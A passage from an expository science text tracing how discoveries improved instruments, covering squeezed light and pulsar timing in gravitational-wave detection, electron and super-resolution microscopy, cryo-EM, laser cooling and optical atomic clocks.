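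The main obstacle to more squeezing is lost light, because ordinary fluctuations replace every squeezed photon that goes missing. If a fraction η of the light survives, the remaining noise power is

η × 10^(−s/10) + (1 − η)

times its normal value. The Virgo detector in Italy generated about 8.5 decibels, but its optical losses were 36 to 43 per cent, according to *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026). With a loss of 40 per cent, the formula leaves only about 3 decibels, and other noise reduced the benefit further. LIGO's planned A♯ upgrade aims for 10 decibels, which no source could deliver if more than a tenth of the light went missing. *LIGO A♯* (2026) therefore includes plans to halve the loss in the squeezed-light source itself, from 2 per cent to 1.

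LIGO and its partners planned a six-month run starting in late October or mid-November 2026. LIGO (2026) projects a detection range of roughly 780 million to 1.06 billion light years for the long run after that.

Squeezing was developed and tested before anyone had detected a gravitational wave, so the improvement it brought did not depend on discoveries made with the detectors. Vladimir Braginsky, Kip Thorne and Carlton Caves worked on its theory from the late 1970s, according to MIT News in *LIGO surpasses the quantum limit*. *A Quantum-Enhanced Prototype Gravitational-Wave Detector* (2008) describes a test that improved a small detector's sensitivity by 44 per cent. The improvement came from a theory of the instrument's limit, but the wish to detect a wave gave physicists a reason to study squeezing, much as Plücker's discharges gave Geissler a reason to build a better pump.

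### Pulsars as clocks

Jocelyn Bell, a student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1967 with a new radio telescope. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star that sends a beam of radio waves past the Earth on each turn. The steadiest ones spin hundreds of times a second, and astronomers can predict their pulses years ahead.

A gravitational wave passing between a pulsar and the Earth makes the pulses arrive slightly early or late. A wave of strain h and period T shifts the arrival times by roughly hT/2π, which is about half a millionth of a second for a strain of 10⁻¹⁴ and a period of ten years. LIGO cannot detect waves this slow, but astronomers can detect them by timing a set of pulsars, called a *pulsar timing array*, for many years.

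One late pulse proves little, since the pulsar may be unsteady or the clock on Earth wrong. Astronomers therefore compare pairs of pulsars. For a background of waves from all directions, theory predicts an average correlation between the shifts of

½ − x/4 + (3/2) x ln x, where x = (1 − cos θ)/2

and θ is the angle between the two pulsars in the sky. This *Hellings–Downs curve* starts at 0.5 for neighbours, falls to about −0.14 at right angles and rises to 0.25 for pulsars on opposite sides of the sky. A faulty clock would shift all the pulsars together and could not produce this pattern.

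In 2023, several groups that time pulsars reported evidence for the pattern expected from a background of low-frequency gravitational waves. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Pulsar Timing Array in the past decade*, credit this progress to better instruments, data analysis and theory. *Pulsar timing arrays* (2026) counts six groups with evidence for the background. Pairs of supermassive black holes are the leading explanation.

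Nobody could have designed this gravitational-wave detector, which compares pairs of pulsars, before their discovery. New pulsar discoveries keep improving it by adding pairs to compare. Twenty pulsars give 190 pairs and 40 give 780. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory under construction in Australia and South Africa, should find many more pulsars. So far, radio telescopes have improved gravitational-wave detection, but nothing learned from the waves has improved a radio telescope.

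### Galaxy clusters as lenses

Astronomers have also found natural lenses. Gravity bends light passing a mass M at distance b through an angle of

4GM/(c²b),

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Light that passes 330,000 light years from the centre of a galaxy cluster, with a hundred trillion times the sun's mass inside that distance, bends by about 40 arcseconds. This can magnify a galaxy far behind the cluster. A source magnified ten times in area sends ten times as much light into the telescope, as if the mirror were about three times as wide. For the 6.5-metre James Webb Space Telescope, that would mean a mirror of about 20 metres.

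*Strong Gravitational Lensing with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) describes how Webb has shifted lensing work towards small sources, such as star clusters and even single distant stars. The lens distorts the source, often shows it several times and cannot be turned towards another target. To correct for the distortion, astronomers need to know how mass is spread through the galaxy cluster that acts as the lens, which they calculate largely from the repeated images. A better telescope finds more of these images, which improves the map of the lens and so the next observation made through it. This is a direct loop, though it changes where astronomers point telescopes rather than how engineers build them.

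Most astronomical discoveries have not improved the instruments used to make them. Astronomers have learned that the universe is expanding and that thousands of planets orbit other stars, but neither discovery helps them make better mirrors. LIGO and its partners had 390 likely detections by January 2025, and none has provided a component for a detector. Pulsars and galaxy clusters are exceptions because astronomers can use them where they are, pulsars as clocks and clusters as lenses. All other parts of a telescope, including the electronic image sensors that replaced photographic plates, have to rely on materials and effects that people can control on Earth.

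## Microscopes beyond the diffraction limit

Unlike astronomers, microscopists can choose what to shine on their specimens and what to attach to them. These choices now let them see details far smaller than the wave nature of light once seemed to allow.

### Abbe's limit

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, who was then working on Zeiss's microscopes, published the diffraction limit in the form microscopists use. Two points blur into one if they are closer than about

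d = λ/(2NA), where NA = n sin α.

The *numerical aperture*, NA, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It equals n sin α, where α is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap between specimen and lens. A sine cannot exceed 1, and the oil that microscopists put in the gap has an index of about 1.5, so good lenses reach an NA of about 1.4. For green light of 550 nanometres, the smallest separation the lens can resolve, d, is 550/(2 × 1.4), or roughly 200 nanometres. A bacterium is about 1,000 nanometres long and a typical protein about 5 across, so a light microscope shows the bacterium's outline and very little inside it.

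### Electrons instead of light

The formula suggests using a shorter wavelength, and electrons have one. An electron accelerated through a voltage V behaves as a wave of length

λ = h/√(2meV(1 + eV/2mc²)),

where h is Planck's constant, m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and c is the speed of light. At 100 kilovolts this is 0.0037 nanometres, about 150,000 times shorter than green light.

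Ernst Ruska, who built the first electron microscope, had never heard of these waves when he began. In 1928 he joined a group in Berlin that was developing cathode-ray tubes to record fast electrical surges in power lines, and he needed to focus the beam to a small spot. Ruska (1986), in *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy*, recalls that Hans Busch in Jena had already calculated that a short magnetic coil focuses electrons as a convex glass lens focuses light. Busch checked the theory against measurements he had made 16 years earlier, which disagreed with it badly, and perhaps for this reason he never tried to form an image. In April 1931 Ruska formed one with two coils in a row, magnifying a platinum grid about 17 times.

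That summer Ruska learned that electrons have a wavelength and was disappointed that it would again limit resolution, until he calculated how short it was. In 1932 he and his colleague Max Knoll divided the electrons' wavelength at 75 kilovolts, 0.0043 nanometres, by the opening angle of their beam, 0.02 radians. They forecast a resolution of 0.22 nanometres, about the size of an atom. Most experts thought this was unrealistic, and it took 40 years to achieve. Ruska's next microscope, finished in 1933, magnified 12,000 times and could already resolve finer detail than a light microscope.

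Physicists had used vacuum pumps to discover cathode rays, and designing an electron microscope required knowing about these rays, so the loop was indirect. The power industry provided the immediate reason for the work.

### Why round lenses blur

A round magnetic lens bends electrons too strongly if they pass far from its axis. This fault, *spherical aberration*, turns a point into a disc of radius Cα³, where α is the half-angle of the beam and C is about a millimetre for a good lens. Diffraction adds a blur of about λ/α, where λ is the electron wavelength. Narrowing the beam therefore reduces the blur from aberration but increases the blur from diffraction. At 100 kilovolts the two are equal when α is about 0.008 radians, and each is then almost 0.5 nanometres, more than a hundred times the electron wavelength.

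An optician can correct a glass lens by adding a diverging lens whose error has the opposite sign. In 1936 Otto Scherzer proved that this cannot work with round electron lenses. Rose explains the proof in *Correction of Aberrations*. Scherzer calculated the error coefficient C by adding up contributions along the path of the beam, and showed that each contribution could be written as a sum of squares. Squares are never negative, so C always has the same sign, and a second round lens cannot cancel the error of the first. Nor can it cancel *chromatic aberration*, which arises because slower electrons bend more.

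CEOS's *Scherzer's theorem* lists the proof's three conditions: the lens fields must be round, they must not change with time, and there must be no electric charge in the space the beam crosses. In 1947 Scherzer pointed out that dropping any one of these would make correction possible, and he proposed a corrector that was not round.

It took 50 years to make an aberration corrector that improved a microscope. Rose describes the failures in *The Long-Lasting Struggle to Achieve Atomic-Resolution Microscopy*. R. Seeliger spent about five years on Scherzer's design from 1948. The corrector produced the intended negative aberration, but the images got no sharper because mechanical and electrical instability blurred them more than the lens did. In 1956 G. Möllenstedt opened the beam so wide that spherical aberration became the main source of blur, and the same corrector then improved the resolution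 about sevenfold. This proved the principle but did not let anyone see anything new. A Chicago group worked on another corrector for six years without finding a suitable setting. Experimenters could not measure the remaining errors and adjust the magnets before the microscope drifted, and eventually funding agencies everywhere refused to pay for more attempts.

In 1991 Maximilian Haider, Harald Rose and Knut Urban persuaded the Volkswagen Foundation to fund a corrector for spherical aberration in electron microscopes, despite the risk. The corrector had two six-pole magnets and two round lenses. The first magnet distorts the beam into a triangular shape and the second undoes the distortion, but both leave a little negative spherical aberration, which cancels the positive aberration of the main lens. In July 1997 the corrector improved the resolution of a 200-kilovolt microscope from 0.24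 to about 0.12 nanometres. By 2009 an improved version on another microscope had reached 0.05 nanometres.

Scherzer's theory suggested how to correct electron lenses, but the technology needed to do it came from outside the field. *Emergence of aberration correctors for electron lenses* concludes that correctors almost certainly had to wait for computers that could simulate the beam, guide the machining and control the lenses.

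Computers have since made some correctors unnecessary. In *ptychography*, a microscope moves the beam across the specimen in overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered electrons at each one. Software then works out what specimen would produce all the patterns. Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Achieving sub-0.5-angstrom-resolution ptychography*, used a widely available commercial microscope with no corrector. They reached a resolution of 0.044 nanometres, according to the Illinois Materials Research Laboratory. In 1997, such a microscope still needed a corrector to reach atomic resolution.

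In *Atom-by-atom Imaging of Moiré Phasons using Electron Ptychography* (2025), Zhang, Ahammed and colleagues imaged two twisted atomic layers in which some atoms almost overlap when seen from above. They could tell atoms apart at a spacing of 0.0147 nanometres. Atoms in such a layer vibrate by 0.005 to 0.006 nanometres at room temperature, which blurs the picture measurably, and the group used this blur to map the vibrations.

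### Frozen proteins

Crystals like these can withstand an intense electron beam, but proteins cannot. Electrons break their chemical bonds, and the vacuum inside the microscope dries them out. In the 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group developed a way to plunge a thin film of protein solution into a very cold liquid, usually ethane, so fast that the water solidifies as a glass before ice crystals can form. This is the basis of *cryo-electron microscopy*, or cryo-EM. The cold also reduces the damage from the electron beam.

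Microscopists must still use very few electrons. *EasyGrid* (2026) describes a typical recording with 40 electrons per square ångström (a hundredth of a square nanometre) and pixels 0.073 nanometres wide, so each pixel receives about 21 electrons. The random variation is √21, or 22 per cent, which hides most of the difference between protein and ice. Microscopists therefore photograph many copies of the same protein, work out how each is oriented, and average the images. Averaging 10,000 copies reduces the noise by a factor of 100. But the copies have to be aligned precisely, and the Molecular Foundry's *Foundry Work Brings Nobel-Winning Cryo-EM into Sharper Focus* (2017) calls this a serious bottleneck when there are tens or hundreds of thousands of images.

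Direct electron detectors removed much of the difficulty in the early 2010s. Older digital cameras converted the electrons into light, which spread the signal and added noise. A direct detector registers electrons in the silicon chip, fast enough to make a film. The recording in *EasyGrid* lasted four seconds and produced 1,135 frames, which software aligned to correct for the specimen's movement.

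By April 2026, cryo-EM had produced 8,386 structures of membrane proteins, compared with 6,170 from X-ray crystallography (Henderson and Hasnain, 2026, *CryoEM in the fast lane of structural biology*). Cryo-EM structures are typically less sharp, with a median resolution of 0.33 nanometres compared with 0.20 for crystals (Wlodawer, Rubach and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative assessment of crystallographic and cryo‐EM models in the Protein Data Bank*). The best cryo-EM structure reaches 0.109 nanometres, but it shows apoferritin, an unusually favourable protein. Apoferritin is a symmetrical shell made of 24 copies of one unit, so each picture of a shell provides 24 views to average. All seven cryo-EM structures at 0.13 nanometres or better are of apoferritin or a related symmetrical protein.

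### Switching off the edges of a spot

Electron microscopes are very hard to use on living cells, so many biologists still need visible light. They often attach *fluorescent* molecules to the part of a cell they want to see. These absorb light of one colour and give off light of a longer wavelength. If two molecules are 20 nanometres apart and glow together, an ordinary microscope shows a single spot. The problem is easier if only one of them glows.

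Stefan Hell proposed a way to arrange this in 1994, while working in Turku in Finland. In *stimulated emission depletion*, or STED, one laser beam excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide. A second beam, shaped like a doughnut, makes the excited molecules around the edge give up their energy at its own wavelength, which a filter can block. Only molecules near the dark centre of the doughnut still fluoresce. The microscope scans both beams across the specimen and records the light at each position. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014) gives the width of the glowing region as

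d = λ/(2NA√(1 + I/Iₛ)),

where I is the peak intensity of the doughnut beam and Iₛ is a constant of the dye, the intensity at which depletion becomes effective. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the square root is 10 and the spot shrinks from 200 nanometres to 20. Shrinking it to 2 nanometres would take about a hundred times more light. Strong light permanently destroys fluorescent molecules, which microscopists call *bleaching*. Because of this, *Fluorescence Microscopy* (2023) puts the practical limit of STED and similar methods at 20 to 40 nanometres.

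### Finding the centre of a spot

The other approach starts from the fact that the centre of a blurred spot can be found much more precisely than its width. Photons from a single molecule land at random around the true position, with a standard deviation σ of about 100 nanometres. The average position of N photons has an error of

σ/√N.

With 400 photons this is 5 nanometres, and with 10,000 it is 100/100, or 1 nanometre.

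The calculation works only if one molecule produced the whole spot. But showing a structure in 20-nanometre detail requires a label at least every 10 nanometres, which puts many labels in each spot. In 1995, Eric Betzig suggested using labels that differed in some property, so that a microscope could locate one sparse group at a time and combine the positions into a dense picture. He did not yet have a good way to create the groups.

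### From a jellyfish to a microscope part

The solution, *green fluorescent protein* (GFP), came from marine biology and genetics. Osamu Shimomura came across the protein in the early 1960s while studying how the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* glows, and used chemistry to isolate it. In the 1990s biologists copied its gene and put it into other organisms, whose cells made their own fluorescent labels.

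A discovery that would help improve microscopes came in 1997, when William Moerner's group used one to study single molecules of GFP variants. The molecules blinked on and off several times and then went dark. Measuring many molecules at once would have averaged out the blinking. Unexpectedly, violet light of 405 nanometres switched the dark molecules on again. Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz and George Patterson then engineered a variant, published in 2002, that stays dark until violet light activates it.

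Betzig had left academic science by then. When he learned of the new protein, he realised that a weak violet pulse would switch on a few scattered molecules at random. Blue light would then make them glow until they bleached, and another pulse would activate the next few. He, Lippincott-Schwartz and Harald Hess published the method in 2006 as *photoactivated localisation microscopy*, or PALM, with images of a protein inside a cell. Nine years after a microscope had revealed a property of a molecule, the molecule had become part of a better microscope.

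Low-temperature equipment also contributed. In 1989, Moerner and Lothar Kador first detected a single molecule in a solid, in a crystal cooled by liquid helium to 4 kelvin. Their result encouraged others, but a year later two groups detected single molecules in liquid at room temperature.

PALM needed switchable proteins, but STED had already passed Abbe's limit without them. Also in 2006, Xiaowei Zhuang's group published STORM, which switched synthetic dyes on and off. Robin Hochstrasser's group published PAINT the same year, using a dye that changes colour when it sticks to its target and so needs no switch. The GFP finding therefore probably did little to make sharper images available sooner. Its lasting benefit is that cells can make the label themselves. Biologists still use GFP in newer methods, sometimes only as a place to attach another label. In *Resolving the structural basis of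 therapeutic antibody function in cancer immunotherapy*, a small antibody fragment attaches to GFP so that the target can be labelled for imaging.

### Fewer photons

Bleaching limits how many photons a molecule can supply, so Hell's group looked for a way to need fewer. Balzarotti, Eilers and colleagues (2016), in *Nanometer resolution imaging and tracking of fluorescent molecules with minimal photon fluxes*, introduced MINFLUX, which uses a doughnut-shaped beam to excite molecules instead of quenching them. A molecule exactly at the dark centre does not glow, and one slightly off-centre glows faintly. The microscope moves the doughnut to several points around the molecule and calculates its position from the brightness at each. If the points span a distance L, the best error along one direction is

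L/(4√N).

For L = 50 nanometres and 100 photons, the localisation precision is 1.25 nanometres, while a camera would give about 10. The user can then shrink L around the new position estimate and measure again. In the first experiments, the group separated molecules 6 nanometres apart.

The sharpest images of whole cells use a different method. In *Ångström-resolution imaging of cell-surface glycans*, Masullo, Almahayni and colleagues (2025) attached six kinds of short DNA strand at random to sugars on human cells. They imaged one kind at a time, using glowing DNA that briefly sticks to the matching strand. Neighbouring sugars usually carried different strands, so they usually appeared in different rounds. Each sugar lit up many times within its round. By the same square-root rule, averaging a hundred position measurements, each with an error of 3 nanometres, reduces the error to 0.3 nanometres.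 They could distinguish two sugars 0.9 nanometres apart, more than 250 times finer than the diffraction limit of their microscope.

### Was a law of physics broken?

Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* explains that Abbe's limit still holds but that microscopes can get around it. No lens in these microscopes focuses light more tightly than diffraction allows, and even the STED doughnut is hundreds of nanometres wide. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described the advance less accurately when it wrote that STED had removed the limit.

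Abbe's formula applies to points that shine at the same time and in proportion to the light they receive. In STED the response is not proportional, because extra light in the doughnut beam makes the glowing region smaller. In PALM, neighbouring points shine at different times. Structured illumination, which lights the specimen with fine stripes but keeps the proportional response, can at most double the resolution. Electron microscopes improve resolution within Abbe's formula by using a much smaller wavelength. Scherzer's theorem also still holds for round, steady lenses.

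For years, super-resolution methods relied on switching molecules on and off, but this is not essential. *Uninterrupted optical resolution of identical point scatterers undergoing nanometric changes in distance* (Hensel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes using MINFLUX to measure the distance between two identical dye molecules that glowed continuously. One was fixed, and the other sat on a DNA arm that swung between two resting places, 13 and 22 nanometres from the first. When the dark line of a laser pattern passes over a single molecule, the fluorescence falls almost to zero. Two separated molecules are never both fully in the dark, so more light remains, and the amount shows how far apart they are.

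### Damage, labels and speed

Radiation damage still limits both kinds of microscope. Cryo-EM spreads the dose over thousands of copies of a molecule, so it works best when many nearly identical copies are available. Its specimens are always frozen. Henderson and Hasnain expect further gains from better detectors and from reducing the movement caused by the beam.

In light microscopy, the label can be larger than the detail it marks. Masullo and colleagues give sizes of 10 to 15 nanometres for an antibody, 5 to 10 for a smaller antibody fragment and less than 1 for the chemical link they used on sugars. A microscope may therefore locate a dye to within a nanometre when the protein it marks is 10 nanometres away. *Nanorulers for Super‐Resolution Microscopy* describes a test on targets at known spacings in which bulky antibody labels hid features less than 30 nanometres apart. Dyes less than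 about 10 nanometres apart also alter each other's light, which is one reason to image neighbours in separate rounds.

Speed is the hardest limit to overcome when watching a protein move. PALM needs many cycles of switching and bleaching, and many proteins change shape before even two labels can be imaged one after the other. Hensel and colleagues followed the midpoint of their two dyes about once a millisecond, but needed 15-millisecond stretches of data to estimate the distance between the dyes. They calculate that a change from 12.5 to 7.5 nanometres could be detected in 12 microseconds if each dye yielded a million detected photons a second, rather than the roughly 100,000 they obtained.

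## Lasers, laser cooling and atomic clocks

The lasers in these microscopes, like atomic clocks, came out of experiments on the exact frequencies at which atoms and molecules absorb radiation. Physicists have improved lasers and clocks together ever since.

### How atoms regulate a clock

An atom can have only certain energies. Radiation can move it from one to another, a change called a *transition*, if the frequency is very close to

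f = E/h,

where E is the difference in energy and h is Planck's constant. Undisturbed atoms of the same isotope all have the same transition frequencies, so every laboratory can use the same reference.

The ticks of an atomic clock come from an oscillator, which may be an electronic circuit or a laser. The atoms keep it at the right frequency:

1. The oscillator sends radiation into the atoms, first slightly below the transition frequency and then slightly above it.
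2. A detector measures how strongly the atoms respond each time.
3. A stronger response at the lower frequency means that the oscillator is running fast, and a circuit slows it down. A stronger response at the higher frequency means the opposite.
4. A counter adds up the cycles. In a caesium clock, 9,192,631,770 cycles make one second.

An atom exposed for a time T responds over a band of frequencies roughly 1/(2T) wide, so a longer exposure gives a sharper reference. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) puts the random error of a clock, as a fraction of its frequency, at about

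σ = (1/Q)√(t/(Nτ)), where Q = f/Δf.

Here Δf is the width of the band, N the number of atoms, t the length of one measurement cycle and τ the total averaging time. If the band is 1 hertz wide, caesium's microwave transition has a Q of about 9 billion. Many newer clocks use a strontium transition in red light, at 429 trillion hertz, which has a Q about 47,000 times higher for the same width.

Fast atoms make poor clocks. Phillips (1998), in *Laser cooling and trapping of neutral atoms*, points out that an atom moving at 300 metres per second crosses a metre of apparatus in 3 milliseconds, which broadens the measured resonance to more than 100 hertz. Relativity also slows a moving clock by the fraction v²/2c², or 5 × 10⁻¹³ at that speed. Averaging does not remove constant shifts like this, so clockmakers correct for all those they know of and estimate how large the remaining error could be,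 which they call the *systematic uncertainty*. An uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶ amounts to one second in about 300 million years.

### From atomic beams to the laser

Isidor Rabi at Columbia University wanted to measure the magnetism of atomic nuclei. In 1938 his group described an apparatus in which one magnet bent a beam of molecules off course and a second bent it back onto a detector. The beam crossed a radio field between the magnets. When the field's frequency matched a transition, the field flipped the nuclei, so the second magnet no longer bent the molecules onto the detector and the signal dropped. The drop was so sharp that Rabi later suggested using it to regulate a clock.

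Rabi used this apparatus to measure an unknown transition with a known frequency. A caesium clock essentially does the reverse, using a known transition to correct its frequency. In 1949 Norman Ramsey, Rabi's former student, replaced the single radio field with two short ones far apart, which gave a sharper signal. Louis Essen and Jack Parry built the first practical caesium clock in England in 1955, with an error of about one part in a billion. Caesium has defined the second since 1967, and by the 1990s the best clocks of this type had an error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

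Charles Townes, also at Columbia, studied how ammonia absorbs microwaves. Einstein had predicted that radiation of the right frequency would make an excited atom or molecule emit more of the same radiation, a process called *stimulated emission*. Normally a gas absorbs more of this radiation than it emits, because more of its molecules are in the lower state. In 1954 Townes, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger used electric fields to sort a beam of ammonia and sent only the excited molecules into a metal cavity, which gave off steady microwaves. They called the device a *maser*. A later hydrogen version is still a standard laboratory clock, and radio observatories use it to time pulsars.

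Townes and Arthur Schawlow explained in 1958 how to do the same with light, and Theodore Maiman built the first *laser* in 1960 from a ruby crystal. An earlier measurement had suggested that ruby wasted nearly all the light it absorbed, but Maiman repeated it, found that little was wasted and went ahead with ruby. Townes and Maiman both relied on *spectroscopy*, the study of which frequencies a substance absorbs and emits.

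### Slowing atoms with light

Two pairs of physicists proposed in 1975 that lasers could cool atoms. The method relies on the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of light for an atom moving towards its source and lowers it for one moving away. It works as follows:

1. Two laser beams cross a gas from opposite sides, both tuned slightly below a transition of the atoms.
2. An atom moving towards one laser absorbs more of that laser's light, because the Doppler effect brings the frequency closer to the transition.
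3. Each photon it absorbs pushes against its motion. A sodium atom slows by 3 centimetres per second.
4. The atom emits a photon in a random direction and can absorb again. Over many cycles, the kicks from emission average out to nearly zero.

Two more pairs of beams slow the atom in the other directions. Stopping a sodium atom that moves at 1,000 metres per second takes about 30,000 photons.

The random kicks never cancel exactly, and they heat the gas slightly. As the atoms slow down the cooling weakens, but the heating does not. The lowest temperature at which they balance is the *Doppler limit*,

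T = hΓ/(4πk),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Γ is the rate at which excited atoms emit. For sodium, Γ is 2π × 10 million per second and the limit is 240 microkelvins (millionths of a kelvin).

Physicists first cooled trapped ions this way in 1978. William Phillips, at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted to do the same with neutral atoms, partly to improve clocks. But after absorbing about 200 photons, a sodium atom has slowed so much that the laser no longer matches its transition. Phillips and Harold Metcalf sent the atoms through a coil whose magnetic field weakened along its length, which kept the transition matched to the laser as the atoms slowed.

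In 1985 Steven Chu's group at Bell Laboratories cooled sodium atoms with three pairs of laser beams. The atoms moved through the light as if through treacle, so the group called it *optical molasses*. The group measured a temperature of 240 microkelvins, exactly the predicted limit, with an uncertainty of 60 below and 200 above. The agreement was misleading, and Chu later blamed the high temperature on a stray magnetic field from an ion pump, a type of vacuum pump developed from Penning's gauge.

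### Colder than theory allowed

Phillips's group found the first discrepancy with theory in 1987. Atoms stayed longest in their molasses when the laser was tuned more than three times as far from the transition as predicted. The group then measured the temperature by switching off the beams and timing how long the atoms took to reach a weak probe beam. For convenience they first put the probe about a centimetre above the centre of the cloud, and they saw no signal. They spent a long time checking the detector before they moved the probe below the cloud, where a signal appeared at once.

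The atoms were too cold to reach the upper probe. At the Doppler limit, a typical sodium atom can rise about 5 millimetres before gravity pulls it back, so many atoms from the top of the cloud would reach the probe. At the measured temperature of about 40 microkelvins, a typical atom rises less than 1 millimetre.

The derivation of the Doppler limit was short and convincing, so the group checked the result in other ways. They repeated Chu's method, which measures how many atoms remain after the beams are briefly turned off, but used a better-defined cloud and allowed for gravity. They also measured how high the atoms could rise and how far they spread sideways as they fell. None of these methods was as precise as timing the fall, but all gave temperatures well below the limit. Chu's group and Claude Cohen-Tannoudji's group in Paris soon confirmed the finding.

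One clue to the cause was that a magnetic field far too weak to matter in the old theory raised the temperature from 40 to 120 microkelvins. That theory assumed an atom with only two energy levels, but sodium's lower level consists of several *sublevels* that a magnetic field separates. Like Scherzer's proof about electron lenses, the derivation was correct but relied on a condition that could be avoided.

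Jean Dalibard and Cohen-Tannoudji worked out the new explanation. Where laser beams cross, the polarisation of the light (the direction in which its waves vibrate) changes over less than a wavelength. The light therefore raises and lowers the energy of each sublevel from place to place, like a row of hills. An atom slows as it climbs a hill. Near the top, the light tends to move it to another sublevel whose energy is low at that point, and the emitted photon carries away the difference. The atom then has to climb again. The two physicists named the process after Sisyphus, who had to push a boulder uphill for ever.

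If this was right, brighter light should make the atoms less sensitive to a magnetic field. In the summer of 1988, Phillips phoned his laboratory from a conference in Paris to ask for the measurement, and the result matched the prediction. The Paris group later cooled caesium to 2.5 microkelvins.

### Fountain clocks

In 1954 Jerrold Zacharias at MIT tried to build a clock in which caesium atoms rose and fell through the same microwave field, but he could not get enough slow atoms. Laser cooling later made such a clock possible. In a *fountain clock*, lasers cool a ball of caesium atoms and toss it up about a metre. The ball passes through a microwave cavity on the way up and again on the way down, up to 0.9 seconds later. Rolston writes in *Observation of Atoms Laser-Cooled Below the Doppler Limit* that this is about a hundred times longer than earlier clocks could observe their atoms.

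The temperature matters because the ball of atoms spreads out in flight. At 1.5 microkelvins, caesium atoms drift apart at about 1 centimetre per second. At caesium's Doppler limit of 125 microkelvins, they would spread about 8 centimetres, and most would miss the cavity's opening, which is about a centimetre wide. The measurements and the new theory showed clockmakers how to reach the lowest temperatures, using weak light tuned far from the transition and almost no magnetic field. Somebody might have built a fountain without the discovery, since atoms in molasses had been colder than the limit before anyone knew it.

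NIST's fountain started work in December 1999 with an uncertainty below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The best fountains now reach 1 or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### Counting the waves of light

Clockmakers had to replace microwaves with visible light to improve their clocks further, but no electronic counter can follow hundreds of trillions of cycles a second. Until about 2000, comparing the frequency of light with a caesium clock took a roomful of lasers and oscillators linked in a chain. The groups of Theodor Hänsch in Germany and John Hall in Colorado replaced the chain with a single pulsed laser, the *frequency comb*.

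A laser that emits short pulses at a steady rate r produces a row of evenly spaced frequencies,

fₙ = f₀ + nr,

where n is a whole number and f₀ is an offset common to all of them. A counter can measure r directly. To find f₀, physicists double the frequency of one line and compare it with the line whose number is twice as high:

2(f₀ + nr) − (f₀ + 2nr) = f₀.

*88Sr+ optical clock with 7.9×10−19 systematic uncertainty* (Lindvall, Fordell and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured frequency of 444,779,044,095,485.373 hertz for a transition in a strontium ion. If a frequency comb has lines exactly 1 billion hertz apart and no offset, line number 444,779 lies about 44 million hertz below that frequency, and ordinary electronics can count the difference.

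### Ion clocks and lattice clocks

An *ion clock* usually holds a single charged atom in an electric field. An *optical lattice clock* holds thousands of neutral atoms in a pattern of light. If everything else is equal, 10,000 atoms reach a given precision in one ten-thousandth of the time a single atom needs, according to the formula for random error.

Another check on the cold sodium helped lead to the lattice clock. In 1989 Phillips's group measured the atoms' temperature from the light they gave off while still in the molasses, and got 84 microkelvins, compared with 87 from timing their fall. The spectrum also had an unexpected narrow peak. It came from atoms trapped in the dips between the hills of light, because an atom held in a space much smaller than a wavelength shows almost no Doppler shift.

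Light that traps an atom also shifts its energy levels, which would make a clock inaccurate. In 2001 Hidetoshi Katori in Tokyo proposed using a *magic wavelength*, at which the light shifts both levels of the clock transition equally and leaves the transition's frequency unchanged. For strontium this is about 813 nanometres. Clockmakers find the exact value by spectroscopy.

Heat radiation from the surrounding walls also shifts the levels. In *Improved systematic evaluation of a strontium optical clock with uncertainty below 1×10−18* (2025), this effect and the lattice light each contribute 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ to a total uncertainty of 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The shift from heat radiation grows roughly as the fourth power of temperature, so it is about 200 times smaller with walls at 77 kelvin than with walls at room temperature. *A Liquid-Nitrogen-Cooled 40Ca+ Ion Optical Clock with a Systematic Uncertainty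 of 4.6×10−19* (2025) describes a calcium clock that uses liquid nitrogen for this reason. Its published uncertainty is 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, slightly lower than the figure in this title.

| Clock | Year | Systematic uncertainty | One second in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical caesium clock | 1955 | 10⁻⁹ | 30 years |
| Best caesium beam clocks | 1990s | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 million years |
| Best caesium fountains | 2020s | 1–2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million years |
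| Ytterbium ion | 2016 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 billion years |
| Strontium lattice | 2024 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 40 billion years |
| Calcium ion | 2026 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 70 billion years |
| Lutetium ion | 2026 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300 billion years |

Two lutetium clocks in Singapore hold the record for accuracy. Arnold (2025), in *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit*, attributes this largely to the choice of ion, because outside disturbances shift this lutetium transition less than the transitions used in other leading clocks. The clocks' accuracy is estimated at 10⁻¹⁹, but 200 hours of comparison have so far shown only that they agree to within 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁹.

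### Clocks that measure height

General relativity predicts that a clock runs faster the higher it is. Near the ground, raising a clock by a height H speeds it up by the fraction

gH/c²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For one metre this is 9.8/(9 × 10¹⁶), or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and for one millimetre it is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. A caesium fountain can barely detect a metre, while the uncertainty of a lutetium clock corresponds to about a millimetre.

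In 2010 physicists at NIST raised one aluminium-ion clock by 33 centimetres relative to another and measured the change in its relative rate. In 2022 a group in Colorado detected the same shift with height within a single cloud of strontium atoms about a millimetre tall. Comparing distant clocks to one part in 10¹⁸ now requires knowing their difference in height to about a centimetre. Conversely, surveyors could use the clocks to measure height.

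### A new definition of the second

Caesium defines the second, so caesium clocks now limit how accurately physicists can express a better clock's frequency in hertz. *Absolute frequency measurement of a 176Lu+ (3D1) standard against the NRC-FCs2 fountain* (2026) reports a ten-day comparison with a caesium fountain. The result had a fractional uncertainty of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, mainly from the fountain. Lindvall's group needed ten months of comparison with international atomic time to reach 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

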